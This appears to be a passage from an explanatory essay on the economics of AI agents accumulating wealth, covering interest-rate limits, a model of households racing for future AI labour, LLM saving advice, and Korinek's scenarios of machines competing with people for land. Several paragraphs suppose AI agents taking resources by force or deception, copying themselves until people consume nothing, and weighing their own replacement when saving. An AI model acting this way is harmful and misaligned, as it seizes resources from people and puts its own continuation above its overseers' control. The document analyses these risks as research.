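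If AI agents did own wealth, they might not trade much with people. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models people and AI agents who repeatedly spend a fixed stock of money, either on each other's services or on producing for themselves. With two agents, neither buys from the other in any equilibrium unless a unit of money gets it at least twice as much that way as producing for itself would. This is because an agent keeps the money it spends on itself, but gets back what it spends on the other only if the other buys something in return. With more agents, there are some equilibria in which the weaker ones buy nothing from far more capable ones and so gain nothing from them. The model has no interest rate or uninsured risk, and it assumes a fixed total of money, so it cannot show whether accumulation would stop, but it suggests that people and AI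 agents might not share one market.

Even in a shared market, savers who buy different goods might earn different real returns. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, points out that the goods machines use get cheaper faster than the goods people use, so machines face higher real interest rates. Suppose a loan pays 4% in terms of ordinary consumption, and computing power gets 25% cheaper each year relative to that consumption. A saver who wants computing power can buy 1.04/0.75 ≈ 1.39 times as much after a year, a real return of about 39%.

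This changes the limit on the interest rate. If the price of what a saver buys is multiplied by q each year, the saver's wealth stays finite, measured in ordinary goods, only if

1 + r < (1 + ρ)·q^(1−γ).

With ρ = 4% and q = 0.75, the highest possible r is −10% if γ is 0.5, 4% if γ is 1, and 39% if γ is 2. Savers with a high γ want steady use of computing power, which will soon be cheap, so they need to save little. Savers with a low γ prefer to wait for the low prices, and their wealth keeps growing at almost any return. These limits hold only while the price keeps falling at this rate.

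Agents may also get resources without trading. Korinek lists extracting payments through superior intelligence and taking resources by force, and gives computer viruses as an existing example. The market argument does not cover such gains, because a thief's return depends on how much others own and can rise as total wealth grows.

Theft would still discourage the victims from saving. If every saver loses 3% of their wealth to theft each year, they will hold capital only at a return about 3 points higher. In the full-insurance example, the interest rate rises from 4.17% to 7.17%, and capital falls from 5.45 to 3.86 units per worker if the thieves consume what they take. Total wealth shrinks, and some of it goes to whoever is best at stealing.

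Open conflict can consume most of the value of what the parties fight over. Suppose ten equally strong agents compete for a resource worth 100, and each agent's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on the fight. An agent that spends x while the others spend X in total expects to gain 100x/(x + X) − x. It raises its spending until 100X/(x + X)² equals 1. If all ten spend the same amount, each spends 9, and together they use up 90. A low interest rate would not restrain this spending and would make it cheaper to borrow for the fight.

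### A race for future AI labour

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, combines a contest of this kind with ordinary saving. The savers are households who expect AI to take over all human work at some uncertain date. From then on, the wages that people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI, and each household's share depends on how much capital it owns at that moment compared with everyone else. If household i owns kᵢ and the average is K, its share is proportional to

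(kᵢ/K)^λ,

where λ measures how much wealth matters. At λ = 0 everyone gets the same share. At λ = 1 a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour.

An extra unit of capital now earns the usual return and also a chance of a larger share of all future wages. Maresca calls the value of that chance the strategic premium. After the change, yearly wages are about equal to yearly consumption, so with his utility function (γ = 1) and discount factor (0.99), a claim to them is worth almost a hundred years' consumption. Starting from normal levels of capital and consumption, a 1% chance that the change comes next year makes the premium worth about 10 extra percentage points of return.

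Maresca takes the chances for each year from two sources, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting website Metaculus. The yearly interest rates at the start are:

| Forecast | Loan length | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 1 year | 3.05% | 9.85% | 10.87% |
| Cotra | 30 years | 7.21% | 12.22% | 13.29% |
| Metaculus | 1 year | 3.07% | 16.34% | 18.51% |
| Metaculus | 30 years | 5.66% | 12.47% | 15.44% |

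These are rates on loans between households. The return on capital falls instead, because households start by saving about 80% of output and capital earns less as the stock grows. The two rates diverge because only capital counts in the competition for future AI labour, so lenders give up a chance at that labour and have to be compensated. Since all the households are alike, nobody ends up lending or gaining a larger share. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone consumes less to get ahead but nobody does.

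The limit still applies at a loan rate of 16%, because the return on capital still falls as capital grows. With Maresca's growth and depreciation rates, the return would fall slightly below zero if households saved 80% of output forever. The strategic premium also shrinks as everyone gets richer, because one more unit then adds less to a household's relative wealth. A race of this kind could therefore raise total wealth well above the level at which ordinary savers stop, without making it infinite.

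Maresca models new wealth from AI as a jump in productivity growth from 1.8% to 30% a year, and keeps the total amount of labour fixed. One objection is that savings would in practice pay for data centres and chips, which add to the supply of labour and capital and could make the jump happen sooner. Saving more would then benefit everyone rather than be self-defeating. Maresca leaves to future work the case where people can build up AI labour through investment, and accepts that the date of the jump probably depends on research spending.

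The objection weakens the case for the predicted interest rates as well as for the prisoner's dilemma. The premium is large because shares of AI labour are set once and last forever. If latecomers could buy more AI labour afterwards, being rich when the change came would be worth much less. Maresca also calls the predicted saving rates extreme. The result is best read as showing the direction in which a race for control would push saving. It would apply to AI agents only if they too expected a contest decided by relative wealth.

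### What AI agents would save for

In a simulated economy, a researcher specifies what the savers want and how they discount the future, but nobody does this for a language model. Developers train it to predict text and then adjust its behaviour, and Hadfield and Koh conclude that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They cite experiments by Mazeika and colleagues in which language models made choices, including ones about risk and time, as if they were maximizing expected utility. They also cite Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, who dispute whether such models have stable preferences.

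In an earlier version of the chapter, Hadfield and Koh report that the best model tested in 2024 did only 33% better than guessing on problems about expected utility and games, and that almost all models in a 2025 study barely beat guessing on questions about maximizing profit. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones. Better reasoning would not determine what preferences a system has, since a system can calculate the best saving plan for any discount rate it is given.

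Choukhmane and colleagues come closest to measuring how a language model would save. They asked about a thousand Americans to write requests for financial advice, then changed the details to fit simulated people at each age and sent the requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When the simulated people followed the advice, almost all of them had a reserve of more than $10,000 by age 30. GPT-5.2 advised saving more when requests mentioned economic uncertainty, which is consistent with a precautionary motive. To explain the advice, a standard model needs an unusually high discount factor, which means an unusually low ρ. Results were similar for the newer GPT-5.6 Terra and for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

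The advice departs from the theory on how to use reserves. People who lose their jobs are told to cut consumption sharply even when they have enough savings to avoid it, and retired people are told to spend too little. A saver who builds a reserve and then hardly touches it behaves rather like someone who wants wealth for its own sake, and the return must fall further before total wealth stops growing. More detailed requests that referred to life-cycle planning produced smoother consumption, which suggests that part of the pattern comes from how people ask.

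All of this is advice to people about their own money, and it may reflect the financial guidance that the models learned from. Such advice would be a weak basis for guessing how an AI agent would manage resources for its own ends. The simulation also uses historical American returns, so its returns do not fall when everyone saves more.

An agent's discount rate might instead come from its situation. Suppose an agent has a ρ of 1% but faces a 10% chance each year that its developer will replace it. If it doesn't value what happens after it is replaced, it will save as if its discount rate were about 12%. But if its successor inherits its resources and pursues the same goal, the risk of replacement gives it no reason to discount.

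People could also choose the preferences of the agents that act for them. Hadfield and Koh note that it often helps to send a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal. In Ariel Rubinstein's standard model of bargaining, two sides take turns making offers, and the less desperate side is the more patient one. If both sides discount by a factor of 0.9 per round, the side that makes the first offer gets 53% of the gains. If its factor rises to 0.99 while the other side's stays at 0.9, it gets 92%. Owners would therefore compete to make their agents patient. If that patience carried over into saving, it would lower the return at which the agents' wealth stops growing.

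Some goals limit how much wealth an agent accumulates even if it doesn't discount the future. Hadfield and Koh quote a proposed task for an agent, which is to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. An agent with only that goal would stop at $1 million, whatever the interest rate.

The argument is harder to apply to agents whose goals never run out, especially if they spend their resources on more agents. The limit in the household models applies to wealth per saver. If the number of savers grows by 10% a year, total wealth can grow at the same rate while the average stays constant. Hadfield and Koh describe an extreme case by Ely and Szentes, in which AI can produce either goods for people or copies of itself. Some machines copy themselves too readily, and buyers cannot fully identify them. These machines take over in every stable equilibrium, until AI produces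 only AI and people consume nothing. A shortage of something the machines cannot make, rather than their impatience, would stop such growth.

### Who would hold the finite total

If machines can reproduce everything they need, returns may not fall. NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* describes a future in which intelligent machines and ordinary capital could both accumulate without bound. Even if total wealth stays finite, AI agents could own most of it.

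Korinek's framework treats people and AI agents alike, as entities that supply labour and use up resources to maintain themselves and multiply. Total output depends on human labour, machine labour and a factor that nobody can reproduce, such as land or energy. Resources that one group uses are unavailable to the other. When machines are not very productive, adding more of them reduces the number of people the economy can support. Once they are productive enough, they add more than they use, and the economy can support more people than it could without them. Korinek also finds that an economy of machines alone is possible, and that machines can absorb resources without being conscious.

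He gives three advantages that could bring AI agents a large share of resources within a market: what they own at the start, higher productivity and greater patience. None of these requires theft, and falling returns don't prevent any of them. A low return even favours patient agents, which could end up owning the capital, as the most patient household does in Becker's economy.

*The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, from the Darden School of Business, reports that Korinek sees technology companies such as Google and Facebook as the clearest present examples of AI agents, because they absorb growing amounts of resources to maintain and improve themselves. He and Joseph Stiglitz have considered two futures, one in which rich people enhance their intelligence and another in which machines separate from humanity. In both, the more productive group takes a growing share of scarce resources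 until most ordinary people cannot afford to live.

Suppose there are 100 plots of land. A person working a plot produces 2 units of food a year and needs 1 to survive, so landless people can pay a rent of up to 1. A machine on the same plot produces goods worth 5, after paying for its own upkeep. Competition for plots pushes the rent up to 5, which landless people can't pay, so they can no longer farm. Total output rises from 200 to 500, its maximum. If people own the land, they collect 500 a year without working. If AI agents own it, they collect the 500, and people without other income starve.

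Korinek's proposed remedies for such a race therefore deal with ownership and income. Governments could guarantee everyone enough to live on, reserve some property rights for people, or steer technology away from uses that compete with people for scarce resources.
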